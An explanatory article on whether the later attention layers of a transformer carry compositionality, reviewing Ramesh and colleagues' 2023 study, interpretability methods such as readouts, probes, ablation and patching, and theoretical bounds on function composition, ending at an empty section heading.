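# Do the later attention layers of a transformer carry compositionality? Evidence from readouts, ablation and circuit studies

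## What it would mean for later attention layers to carry compositionality

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) claimed that the attention layers in the second half of a transformer are critical to compositionality, which is a network's ability to chain functions it has learned into new ones. They later replaced this with the claim that attention layers select which function to apply and feed-forward layers apply it.

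The original claim placed composition in the back half of the network. The revision divides the work between two kinds of component and doesn't specify where in the network it happens. Whether either claim is right depends largely on what "critical" means, because a component can be critical in one sense but not in another.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in toy tasks, single symbols. It holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector starts as a code for the token, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing and layers affect one another only through what they write into it. After the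 last layer, an output matrix called the *unembedding* turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

A layer makes two additions to the stream. Its *attention sublayer* writes first, and its *MLP sublayer* (for multilayer perceptron, the "feed-forward layer" of the revised claim) writes second. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set this out in four equations, with $h_l$ for the residual stream that enters layer $l$:

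$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. The MLP works on $\hat{h}_l$, which includes the attention output of the same layer, so a single layer can fetch information and then transform it. Since sublayers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a value that layer 3 writes is still there at layer 10 unless a layer in between cancels it.

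The MLP and the Norm treat each position separately. What they produce at position $t$ depends on the vector at position $t$ and on nothing else. Attention is different. Leaving out the Norm, its output at position $t$ is

$$a_l[t] = \sum_{r} \sum_{t' \le t} A^r_{t,t'} \, W_O^r W_V^r \, h_l[t'],$$

where $r$ runs over the sublayer's *heads*, units that work in parallel. The weights $A^r_{t,t'}$ fix how much position $t$ takes from each position $t'$ up to and including itself, and the network computes them from how well the vectors at the two positions match. The matrices $W_O^r W_V^r$ fix what the head takes and in what form it writes the result down. This sum is the only place in the layer where a vector from another position enters. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the point with a transformer that has no layers at all: the best it can do is guess the next token from the current one, "Obama"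 after "Barack".

Any task that combines several tokens needs attention somewhere in the network, so finding that composition needs it would be unsurprising. The 2023 claim is informative because it specifies the latter half of the network rather than any part of it, and compositionality rather than any use of context.

The split between moving and transforming is also looser than the equations may suggest, because $W_O^r W_V^r$ transforms the vector it moves. If a network stores ten digits as ten linearly independent vectors, a wide enough head can apply any fixed digit-to-digit table as it copies them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes attention as primarily routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts. The architecture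 does not reserve the lookup for the MLP, however, so the revised claim needs evidence as much as the original did.

### Composition, in one pass or several

To compose two functions is to apply one to the output of the other, written $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the first step and $g$ the second. Researchers who want to study this cleanly often use lookup tables with arbitrary entries. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, introduced the task for recurrent networks, an older architecture. The version in *Transcoding compositionally* (2019) has eight random one-to-one tables over strings of three bits, so each table has only eight entries. The lookups are trivial by design, and the difficulty lies in treating the input as a sequence of steps and not as one unanalysed whole. Ramesh and colleagues used tables over ten symbols. Here are two such tables on the digits:

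| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 3 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| $g(x)$ | 6 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

If the input is 2, table $f$ sends it to 5, and table $g$ sends 5 to 8, so $g(f(2)) = 8$. The 5 is the *intermediate answer*. Applying the tables in the opposite order gives a different result, because $g$ sends 2 to 9 and $f$ sends 9 to 4.

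If a network was trained on "$f$ then $g$" for all ten digits, it could store the combination as a third table that sends 2 directly to 8, without computing the intermediate 5. Experimenters therefore train the network on each function and some combinations, then test it on the combinations they left out. Getting these unseen combinations right is called *compositional generalization*.

There are two ways to pose the problem. In the *direct format* the network must give the result at once. In the *step-by-step format* it writes out the intermediate answer first:

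- direct: `f g 2 =` continues with `8`
- step-by-step: `f g 2 =` continues with `5 8`

A transformer produces each token with one *forward pass*, a single run through all its layers. In the direct format, one pass must do both lookups, and $g$ must happen in later layers than $f$ because it needs the 5 as input. In the step-by-step format, the first pass produces the 5, which is added to the input as an ordinary token, and the next pass only has to do $g$. The same layers can therefore do both lookups in separate passes.

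The meaning of a claim about later layers therefore depends on the format. In the direct format, "the later layers do the second step" is a sensible hypothesis. In the step-by-step format, which Ramesh and colleagues used for their layer-by-layer analysis, each pass performs one step and the written text links the steps together. Late layers could then be essential to every step without playing any special role in joining them.

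### Four meanings of "carry"

Imagine a network of twelve layers that answers `f g 2 =` correctly in the direct format. Its later half is layers 7 to 12. Suppose it works like this:

| Layer | Sublayer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | attention | copies the identity of $f$ to the position of the digit |
| 3 | MLP | turns 2 into 5 |
| 5 | attention | copies the identity of $g$ to the position of the digit |
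| 6 | MLP | turns 5 into 8 |
| 10 | attention | copies the 8 to the position of the equals sign |
| 11 | MLP | rewrites the 8 in the code that the unembedding reads |

Which layers carry the composition depends on what "carry" means. Information moves between tokens in layers 2, 5 and 10, the network applies a function in layers 3 and 6, and the result becomes readable at the output position only after layer 11.

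In the remaining sense, a layer carries compositionality if performance fails without it. More layers meet this criterion, and it is harder to predict which ones will. All six sublayers in the table qualify, and the MLP of layer 1 might too, if it cleans up the digit codes on which both lookups rely. But if layer 4 contains a spare head that also copies the identity of $g$, an experimenter can remove the attention sublayer of layer 5 and see no change, even though that sublayer moves information in normal operation.

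We can test the 2023 claim on this network. In its later half, only the attention sublayer in layer 10 does anything. Removing it makes accuracy collapse, and the 8 appears at the output position right after it, in layer 11. From those two observations alone, someone could fairly conclude that later attention is critical to the task. They would be wrong to add that composition happens there, because the network has finished composing by layer 6. Layer 10 would be just as necessary for the prompt `f 2 =`, which involves no composition.

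A different network of the same size might apply $f$ in layer 6, use attention to fetch the identity of $g$ in layer 8, and apply $g$ in layer 9. In that network, later attention helps join the steps. The two networks give identical answers, and some standard measurements would not distinguish them either.

### What each tool can detect

The *unembedding readout* applies the output matrix directly to the residual stream from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it as the "logit lens" in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Ramesh and colleagues call theirs a linear probe, a name also used for a different tool. The readout shows only where an answer becomes readable. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, and the correct guess appeared only in the very last layers. The readout can't show whether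 those layers retrieved the word or just converted a copy that was already there into a readable form.

We can conclude even less from a blank readout. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same thing, and the readout would return nonsense. Something like this happens in practice. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) got nothing interpretable from the plain readout before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. Their method, which learns a small translation for each layer, produced sensible predictions earlier. An experimenter with only the plain readout would have placed the start of the prediction well into the later half of the model. But the learned translation is trained to match the model's final output, and according to Barez and colleagues it skips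 over intermediate computation more than the plain readout does, which is a drawback for anyone looking for intermediate answers.

A *trained probe* is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict some property, such as the intermediate digit, from the residual stream. It can detect information encoded in ways the unembedding cannot read, so it tests whether the information is present, a weaker condition than being ready for output. A flexible enough probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Researchers guard against this by training the same probe on random labels and comparing the two scores.

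Neither the readout nor the probe can establish that the network uses the information they find. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe can recover nesting depth, distance and the bracket on top of the stack. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket ruined it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also finds the reverse mismatch, in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the object positions flipped the answer although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from those positions, but changing them no longer affected the answer. The final-layer result is awkward for claims about later layers that rest on what a probe can read there. In language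 models, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, intervened on the internal features that lined up best with a truthfulness probe and flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases, against 17.6% for features they chose by also considering how active each one was.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution and measures how much performance drops. In the equations above, the attention of layer $l$ can be ablated by setting $a_l$ to zero or to its average over many inputs, and the whole layer can be skipped by setting $h_{l+1} = h_l$. Ablation tests whether the network needs the component, but performance can also drop because the removal gives later layers a kind of input that didn't occur in training.

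Ablation can tell us about composition in particular only with a *single-step control*, which measures the effect of the same removal on $f$ alone and on $g$ alone. If an ablation leaves each single lookup correct 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the two-step problem will come out right about 81% of the time. Errors in the single lookups would then account for the whole fall from 100% to 81%, even though it looks like damage to composition. In the imaginary network above, the control would show that the damage from removing layer 10 is not specific to composition, because `f 2 =` would fail along with `f g 2 =`.

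*Patching* replaces an internal state with one from another run. For example, we can run the network on `f f 2 =`, where the right answer is $f(5) = 1$, and save the output of layer 5's attention sublayer at the digit's position. We then run `f g 2 =` and insert the saved output in the same place. If the answer changes from 8 to 1, the identity of the second function travels through that sublayer. This makes patching well suited to finding where information moves. A finer variant, *path patching*, replaces only what one component passes to another.

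The direction of the swap affects the conclusion. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Inserting a state from a working run into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting a state from a corrupted run into a working run tests whether the original state was necessary.

The place where the network applies a function is the hardest of the four to identify, and no single tool is enough. It requires comparing a sublayer's input with its output, finding the 2 in the first and the 5 in the second, and then intervening to confirm that later layers depend on that 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, sets a similar standard for internal mechanisms in general: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and the effect should hold on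 examples that weren't used to find the mechanism.

A small experiment from April 2026 illustrates why it helps to combine readouts with ablation. *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer*, a forum post, compares two eight-layer transformers that combine six symmetries of a triangle in order, in the direct format. Both answer almost perfectly. In the first, the unembedding readout found intermediate answers appearing in sequence between layers 1 and 5. In the second, it found none above chance, and the final answer began to emerge at layer 3, too early for six successive steps. The second network could still have stored intermediate answers in a form the readout could not detect, so the experimenter zeroed the residual stream at the layers by which each intermediate answer had to exist. The first network's accuracy collapsed but the second's did not, as one would expect if the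 second had memorised combined results instead of working through the steps.

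## The 2023 study that made the claim, and how its authors revised it

Ramesh and colleagues based their original claim on unembedding readouts, attention maps and a comparison with another architecture. They did not remove a head or a layer from a trained network, either in the first version of the study or in the one they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. The "ablations" in the ICML version are networks that they trained from scratch with a different depth, width or number of heads. We can therefore use the study to learn where an answer becomes readable and, in one very small network, where information moves, but not which parts a trained network needs.

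### The task

The networks are versions of nanoGPT, a compact implementation of the GPT architecture. The standard one has twelve layers, twelve attention heads per layer and a 120-dimensional residual stream. A prompt opens with five *task tokens*, each naming a function, and continues with six *data tokens* drawn from a vocabulary of ten. Every function maps one string of six tokens to another.

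The functions come in two families. A *bijection* is a one-to-one lookup table, like $f$ and $g$ above, that changes each of the six tokens separately. A *permutation* keeps the tokens and changes their order. Most of the experiments use only bijections.

Each of the five places in the prompt has four functions of its own. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, can go in any place, so there are $5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$ functions in all. A composition is *in-order* if every function is in its own place. Each place then has five choices, its four functions and the identity, which gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ in-order compositions. If any function can go in any place, there are $21^5 = 4{,}084{,}101$ compositions. Nearly all of these are *out-of-order*, meaning that at least one function is outside its own place.

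For each experiment, Ramesh and colleagues generated 100,000 training strings from a chosen subset of compositions. They tested the network on 1,000 inputs per composition and counted how many of the final six tokens it got right. Guessing would get about 10% of these tokens right.

### Success step by step, failure in one pass

In the step-by-step format, the network writes out the whole six-token string after each function. Training on 100 random in-order compositions, about 3% of the 3,125 possible, brought accuracy over all of them to 100%. Accuracy was 98% with 50 training compositions and 75% with 25.

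Training on individual functions did not teach the network to compose them reliably. Ramesh and colleagues trained one network on only the 21 compositions in which at most one function differs from the identity. It was perfect on single functions, but its accuracy fell to 47% on in-order compositions of two functions, 14% on three and chance level on four or five. One possible reason is that this training set doesn't show whether a function should act on the original string or on the previous step's output, because the two are identical when every other function is the identity. A network that always used the original string would make no mistakes in training but would fail as soon as two functions were active. Adding ten in-order compositions to the training set raised average accuracy over all 3,125 such compositions from 14% to 93%.

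The network also learned the functions in a way that depended on their positions in the prompt. After training on 100 in-order compositions, it scored 10% to 13% when even one function was out of place. One failed step is enough to cause this, because the score covers only the final string. Adding out-of-order compositions to the training data helped only partly. When all five functions were active and out of place, the best training set gave a score of 48%.

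Accuracy was much lower with the direct format. The accuracies below are averages over all compositions, including those in the training set, so the last column gives, for comparison, the score a network would get by memorising its training compositions and guessing the rest. That score is $s + 0.1(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of all compositions that the training set covers.

| Functions | Format | Compositions in training | Accuracy | Memorising and guessing |
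|---|---|---|---|---|
| five bijections | step-by-step | 100 of 3,125 | 100% | 13% |
| five bijections | direct | 500 of 3,125 | 21% | 24% |
| five bijections | direct | 1,000 of 3,125 | 38% | 39% |
| five bijections | direct | 2,000 of 3,125 | 66% | 68% |
| two bijections | direct | 250 of 625 | 44% | 46% |
| two bijections | direct | 500 of 625 | 88% | 82% |
| a permutation and a bijection | direct | 100 of 625 | 87% | 24% |
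| a permutation and a bijection | direct | 250 of 625 | 99% | 46% |

For five bijections, the direct results are about what memorisation would produce, so an accuracy of 66% probably reflects no composing. With two bijections and 500 training compositions, the network did slightly better than memorisation would. If it got all 500 right, it averaged about 40% on the 125 unseen compositions, which is above chance but far from reliable. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the network needing copies of the same function at several depths.

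The direct format did work for a permutation followed by a bijection. They suggest this is because a permutation concerns a token's position and a bijection concerns its value. This case should also be treated separately because the two functions give the same result in either order. Take the string 2 4 7, the permutation that reverses it, and the table $f$ from the previous section. Reversing first gives 7 4 2, which $f$ turns into 2 8 5. Applying $f$ first gives 5 8 2, and reversing this also gives 2 8 5. Neither function depends on the other's output, so a network can fetch the token from the right position and look up its value without forming an intermediate string.

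So none of these networks reliably learned to carry out two dependent steps in one pass. Only the networks that wrote out each step generalised to long chains.

### Readouts and attention maps

For the readout, Ramesh and colleagues used a twelve-layer network trained step by step on 100 random in-order compositions of five bijections. After every attention and MLP sublayer, they checked whether the top prediction was the correct next token, and they averaged the results over 1,000 inputs and 200 compositions. Accuracy rose sharply in the last few layers. The jumps came right after MLP sublayers, and accuracy rarely rose after attention.

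Ramesh and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks of fifteen depths, from one layer to sixty. In most of them, accuracy rose in the second half of the layers, which is the pattern that the phrase "latter half" describes. The rise was more gradual in deeper networks.

One sentence in the caption to the curves for the fifteen depths contradicts the rest of the paper. There the authors wrote that accuracy increases sharply after an *attention* layer in every architecture. In the main text, the caption to the twelve-layer curves and the appendix discussion of the same fifteen networks, they wrote that it increases after MLPs. The first caption is probably a slip, since the other three statements agree, but it remained in the ICML version. A reader who relied on it would think the readouts support the claim about attention much more strongly than they do.

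The attention maps come from a one-layer network, because the maps of a twelve-layer network are hard to read. Ramesh and colleagues trained it step by step on 50 random in-order compositions of five bijections. They fixed the task tokens and averaged the attention weights over 1,000 inputs. At each position, nearly all the weight went to the task token for the current step and the data token that the function had to transform.

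In this task, attention has to fetch both the function's name and its input. When the network is about to write the first token of a new string, its current position holds the last token of the previous string, and the token it has to transform is five positions back. The distance is the same for the other tokens. Attention would therefore have to fetch the input even if the prompt contained only one active function.

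The maps were also identical for different choices of task tokens. This suggests that the network attends to task tokens by position, regardless of which functions they name. At the third step, it attends to the third task token, whatever that token is. Attention "selects" the function in the sense that it retrieves the information at the correct position.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran the readout on a one-layer network. Accuracy did not increase after the attention sublayer but rose sharply after the MLP, so they concluded that the MLP computes the function entirely. However, a one-layer network allows only two readings, and the second is of the network's output, where accuracy must be high if the network works. Only the lack of a rise after attention is informative, and it is weak evidence that attention contributes nothing to the computation.

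### Why a late rise does not locate composition

The readouts come from networks that work step by step, applying only one function per forward pass. Given `f g 2 =`, such a network might make the 5 readable at layer 11 of the first pass and the 8 readable at layer 11 of the next. The curve rises late both times, but the written 5, rather than layer 11, joins the two steps.

The prompt `f 2 =` could produce the same curve. Comparing readouts for prompts with one active function against readouts for prompts with several would show whether the late rise has anything to do with composition. This is the single-step control from the previous section, applied to a readout instead of an ablation. The 3,125 compositions include some with four identities, so Ramesh and colleagues had suitable prompts, but they report only the average over compositions.

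Even for a single lookup, the rise shows at best the latest point by which the lookup has happened. The lookup may happen well before the rise, because training scores only the network's final output and does not directly train the middle layers to keep a result in readable form.

Such a delay is more likely because these networks use the same matrix to encode input tokens and to read out predictions, so the unembedding can directly decode any data token that attention fetches. If attention brings in a 2 and an MLP adds a 5, the readout may continue to show 2 until some layer cancels it or the 5 outweighs it. In the one-layer network that the authors constructed by hand to prove that the task is solvable, the MLP adds the result and subtracts both the old data token and the function's name. A trained network might add and subtract in different layers, in which case the jump would mark the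 layer where the old token disappeared.

Another gap in the evidence is that accuracy jumps after MLPs, whereas the claim concerns attention. In the appendix, Ramesh and colleagues hypothesize that the MLPs succeed because attention passes them the right inputs. That is plausible, and some attention sublayer has to supply those inputs, but even for a late MLP it need not be a late one. Because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, a head in layer 2 could fetch the function's name and the data token for an MLP in layer 11 to use. The readout would look the same if attention in layer 11 had fetched them, and only an intervention could distinguish the two.

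### Depth, and networks without attention

Ramesh and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer, which has no later layers, also generalises to unseen in-order compositions in the step-by-step format. This rules out the strongest reading of the original claim, that composition in this task requires later attention layers. The result is still consistent with a weaker reading, that a twelve-layer network does its essential work in its later layers, because a network can rely on layers that a smaller network does without.

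More depth did not help either. Accuracy fell when the number of layers became very large, which the authors attribute to the difficulty of training deep networks. In the one-layer network, width mattered a lot, but the number of attention heads made no difference. The network needed about 500 hidden units in its MLP, although one unit for each pair of function and data token would take only 210 ($21 \times 10$). This fits the idea that the MLP works as a lookup table, but widening the network also enlarges its attention sublayer.

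The other argument for attention was a comparison with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which have no attention. An LSTM reads tokens one at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs of several sizes step by step on 50 in-order compositions of five bijections. Several scored over 99% on the compositions they were trained on, but none exceeded 28.8% on unseen ones. A transformer trained on the same number of compositions reached 98% over all 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues took this as further evidence that attention layers are important for compositionality.

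The two architectures differ in much more than attention. A transformer can go back to any earlier token, while an LSTM has to carry all five function names through the whole string until it needs them. The transformer also has MLP sublayers, a residual stream and explicit position codes. Because the LSTM lacks all of these, we can't tell which difference caused its failure. The comparison also removes attention from every layer, so it provides no evidence about later attention in particular.

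For the ICML version, Ramesh and colleagues added a test that relies less on memory. They rearranged the prompt so that each function's name comes directly before its output: data, first function, first output, second function, and so on. With this prompt and 100 training compositions, the best LSTM reached 88.5%. Part of the improvement may come from the larger training set, since the earlier LSTMs had only 50 compositions. Ramesh and colleagues stress that the LSTMs still fell short of perfect accuracy, and they conclude that the transformer's architecture must contribute something beyond its ability to reach distant tokens. They may be right. The result also suggests that much of attention's contribution to this task is retrieval from a distance, because a network with no attention was mostly accurate once the function's name was nearby.

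The results are similar in the direct format. With 250 of 625 compositions of a permutation and a bijection in training, the best LSTM scored 69.1%, far below the transformer's 99%. But memorising the training compositions and guessing on the rest would have given only 46%, assuming that the LSTM's average covers all 625 compositions, as the transformer's does. Ramesh and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that LSTMs show no compositional generalization in any of their set-ups.

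### From "latter half" to "select and apply"

Ramesh, Khona and colleagues released the first version of the study on 21 November 2023 under the title *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, which they later changed. They listed four findings in the abstract. The fourth was that attention layers in the latter half of the model "are critical to compositionality". In the introduction, they called these layers' role "crucial" and cited linear probing, their name for the unembedding readout, as the method that showed it.

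Ramesh and colleagues replaced the fourth finding when they retitled the study *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. They now report that attention layers "select which capability to apply" and that feed-forward layers execute it. The abstract no longer contains the words "latter half" or suggests that attention alone matters. The other three findings stayed much the same: transformers generalise to very many compositions, they do so better when they work step by step, and the order of functions in the training data limits which compositions they can perform.

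The ICML version keeps the new fourth finding and narrows the first to "linear chains", in which each function takes the output of the one before. This excludes compositions in which one function combines the outputs of two others. The authors don't discuss the earlier claim, but they still describe their probing results as showing the critical role of attention layers, and the late rise across depths still appears in the appendix.

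The revised claim fits the evidence better. It holds that the MLPs apply the functions, which matches the jumps in the readout, and that attention fetches information, which matches the one-layer maps. It also matches the network that the authors constructed by hand. But the construction shows only that a transformer could work this way, and attention weights show which positions a head attends to, not whether the network uses the information retrieved from them. Patching an attention sublayer's output between prompts that name different functions would properly test this division between attention and the MLPs, but no version of the study includes this test.

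One of their behavioural results is also hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the division. If attention copied the name of a function and an MLP looked up the result for that name and data token, the name's position in the prompt wouldn't matter, and a function that had always come first in training would work equally well in second place. Yet the twelve-layer network that was perfect on in-order compositions fell to about chance level when a single function moved. Either the selection or the application must therefore depend on position as well as name. The hand-built network has no such dependence, so the trained network can't be a straightforward copy of it.

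Ramesh and colleagues suspect that in networks with more than one layer, the functions are spread over the layers, with different MLPs holding different lookup tables. Attention heads in each layer would detect whether the prompt calls for a function stored in that layer's MLP. If it does, they would pass the data token through that MLP. Otherwise, another layer would apply the function.

This hypothesis weakens the original claim, because an early attention sublayer would be just as important as a late one for any function stored in an early MLP. It is also hard to reconcile with the readouts. If the twenty lookup tables were spread evenly over twelve layers and each result became readable immediately, the readout would be right about half the time at the midpoint. The sharp rise in the last few layers means either that most of the tables are stored late or that early results stay unreadable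 until late layers translate them. Plotting the readout separately for each function would help distinguish these explanations. If the tables are in different layers and their results are readable immediately, each function's curve should jump at its own depth, whereas a shared translation step would make all the curves jump together. The published curves average over functions, so they can't show which happened.

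## Theory: how many layers composition needs and in what order

It takes experiments to find out whether a particular network composes in its later layers, but a proof can show whether any setting of the weights lets a network of a given size compose functions. The results depend on whether the lookup tables are in the network's weights, as in the 2023 study, or in the prompt.

### Two networks built by hand

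Ramesh and colleagues built a network by hand for each format, using a simplified architecture. Every function name and every digit has its own coordinate in the residual stream, and position codes have further coordinates. The attention has no softmax, which normally makes the attention weights sum to one.

In the step-by-step format, one layer is enough. Take the prompt `f g f 2`, with the same digit tables as before. The network should write `5 8 6`, because $f(2)=5$, $g(5)=8$ and $f(8)=6$. The prompt fills positions 1 to 4, and the first two digits that the network writes fill positions 5 and 6. In the construction, position 4 has the same code as position 1, position 5 the same as position 2, and position 6 the same as position 3. Attention depends only on these codes, so each of the later positions receives the function name it needs:

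| Pass | Current position | Attention copies | MLP replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, which holds 2 | `f` from position 1 | 2 with 5 |
| 2 | 5, which holds 5 | `g` from position 2 | 5 with 8 |
| 3 | 6, which holds 8 | `f` from position 3 | 8 with 6 |

The MLP has one hidden unit for each pair of function and digit. In the first pass, only the unit for $f$ and 2 is active, and it changes the 2 to 5. The MLP ignores the position codes, so it uses the same table for $f$ in the first and third passes.

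For the direct format, the construction for three functions has three layers, and all the computation happens at position 4. Each layer uses its own part of the position code, so position 4 receives the first function name in layer 1, the second in layer 2 and the third in layer 3. The digit there changes from 2 to 5, then to 8, then to 6. All three layers contain the same MLP with the full set of tables.

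Ramesh and colleagues conjecture that the direct format needs a number of layers proportional to the number of functions in the chain, unless the network is enormously wide. A single layer would have to store more than four million combinations separately.

### Why one pass can require several copies of a function

The imaginary network described earlier, with $f$ in layer 3 and $g$ in layer 6, can't compute $f(g(2)) = f(9) = 4$ in one pass, because the 9 appears only after the layer that applies $f$.

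A second copy of $f$ in layer 9 would solve this. The network could then use layers 3 and 6 for $g(f(x))$ and layers 6 and 9 for $f(g(x))$. It could also apply $f$ twice, but applying $g$ twice would take another copy of $g$. A network that works through the chain one function at a time, and can apply any function at any of $L$ steps, needs $L$ copies of each function, while one copy is enough in the step-by-step format.

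A network with copies of $f$ in layers 3 and 9 has no single layer that computes $f$. Suppose it uses the layer 3 copy whenever $f$ comes first. Removing the layer 9 copy would then break $f(g(x))$ but leave $g(f(x))$ and both single lookups intact. Damage to a late MLP would therefore impair composition in a way that a single-step control could not account for. Some trained models seem to fail on unseen combinations because their upper layers lack the facts needed for the second step.

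The argument explains less about the 2023 networks than Ramesh and colleagues suggest. In their in-order compositions, each function has a fixed place in the chain, so a network needs only one copy of each, provided that its layers are in the right order. The direct-format networks still failed on these compositions. They also had enough examples, even though Ramesh and colleagues estimate that the direct format needs about $L$ times as many training compositions, because the network has to learn each function separately at each depth. Training included 2,000 of the 3,125 compositions, so each function appeared in its place about 400 times. Their other explanation is more convincing: gradient descent finds weights that memorise the training combinations, even though weights that compose exist.

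### When the prompt lists the functions

Most of the proven lower bounds concern lookups in tables given in the prompt. The prompt might list everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), then ask for the profession of John's mother. Attention has to find the entry for John first, because it can't look for Helen's profession until that lookup has produced her name.

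Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer cannot do this reliably for large tables. Let each table have $n$ entries, and let the layer have $H$ heads, each with an output of $d$ numbers at $p$ bits per number. The layer must fail on some inputs if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

The proof models the layer as communication between three people. Faye has the table for the first step, $f$, Grace has the table for the second, $g$, and Xavier has the query $x$ and must announce $g(f(x))$. (Peng and colleagues swap the letters $f$ and $g$.) Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other.

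Faye can send $f(x)$. Grace doesn't know $f(x)$, so she can't tell which of her entries Xavier needs and has to send the whole table. There are $n^n$ possible tables, so this takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If she sends fewer, at least two different tables produce the same message, and Xavier will give a wrong answer for one of them whenever $f(x)$ points to an entry where they differ.

Grace can send only a limited message through an attention layer. Each head's output at the query position is a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another, and each sum splits into parts from Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens. For each of the $H$ heads, Grace contributes $d$ numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator. At $p$ bits per number, her message has $H(d+1)p$ bits.

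The theorem also bounds the error rate. With random tables, a layer with half the required capacity gets at least one query in six wrong. But the theorem applies only to large tables. One layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 heads with 64 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, its capacity is 12,480 bits, so the tables must have more than about 1,200 entries.

The theorem also doesn't separate composed questions from single-step ones. Peng and colleagues point out that their reasoning covers a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. That token doesn't contain the name, so a single layer would have to identify the person and look up the birthplace at the same time. The proof rules out using the result of one retrieval to direct another in the same layer, and even a question about a single fact can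 require this.

Later work shows how far the limit depends on the kind of attention. The proof by Peng and colleagues assumes limited numerical precision. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) removes that assumption for one-layer transformers and introduces a modified attention mechanism that composes two functions in one layer of constant size. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) considers a single attention layer combined with recurrent layers, which read the prompt in sequence. For this combination, the best known lower bound on size is of order $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n \log n$, although the true requirement might be higher.

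### Composing attention heads is a different thing

Researchers also use "composition" for the way attention heads in different layers work together. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) summarises three forms that Elhage and colleagues distinguished. A head sets its attention weights by matching a *query* from the current position against a *key* from each position it can attend to, then moves a *value* from the positions with high weight. If an earlier head's output feeds into the query, it changes what the later head matches the keys against (*query composition*). If it feeds into the keys, it changes which positions match (*key composition*). If it feeds into the values, it changes the information the later head moves (*value composition*).

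The standard example is the *induction head*, which continues a repeated pattern. If "Barack Obama" appeared earlier and the text reaches "Barack" again, the head predicts "Obama". A head in an earlier layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "Obama" also carries the label "preceded by Barack". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Barack" matches that label, and the head copies "Obama" from there. This is key composition because the label is part of the key.

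Yet the induction head does only one lookup, from "Barack" to "Obama", so it composes heads but not functions in the sense of $g(f(x))$. The hand-built network for the direct format composes functions without relying on composition between attention heads. Its layer 2 attention uses a position code to find the next function name and doesn't need the output of the layer 1 attention. The two functions are composed because the second MLP takes the first MLP's output as input.

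A small transformer needs two layers to implement an induction head. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that in a one-layer transformer that solves the task, the number of heads times the width times the precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) shows that two layers are enough even with one head per layer and no MLPs.

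The early head can be essential without contributing directly to the output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a two-layer network on a task that induction heads solve, then removed the layer 1 heads' direct contribution to the output while leaving the layer 2 heads' inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. In an unembedding readout, the whole answer would appear to come from layer 2, although layer 2 depends on the labels it receives from layer 1.

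A circuit that spans several layers also doesn't prove that the task requires several layers. GPT-2 small uses a chain of heads across several layers to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari trained a network with one layer, two heads and no MLPs on a symbolic version of this task, with a fixed template and six names, and it got every answer right.

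### Each extra layer can double the number of steps

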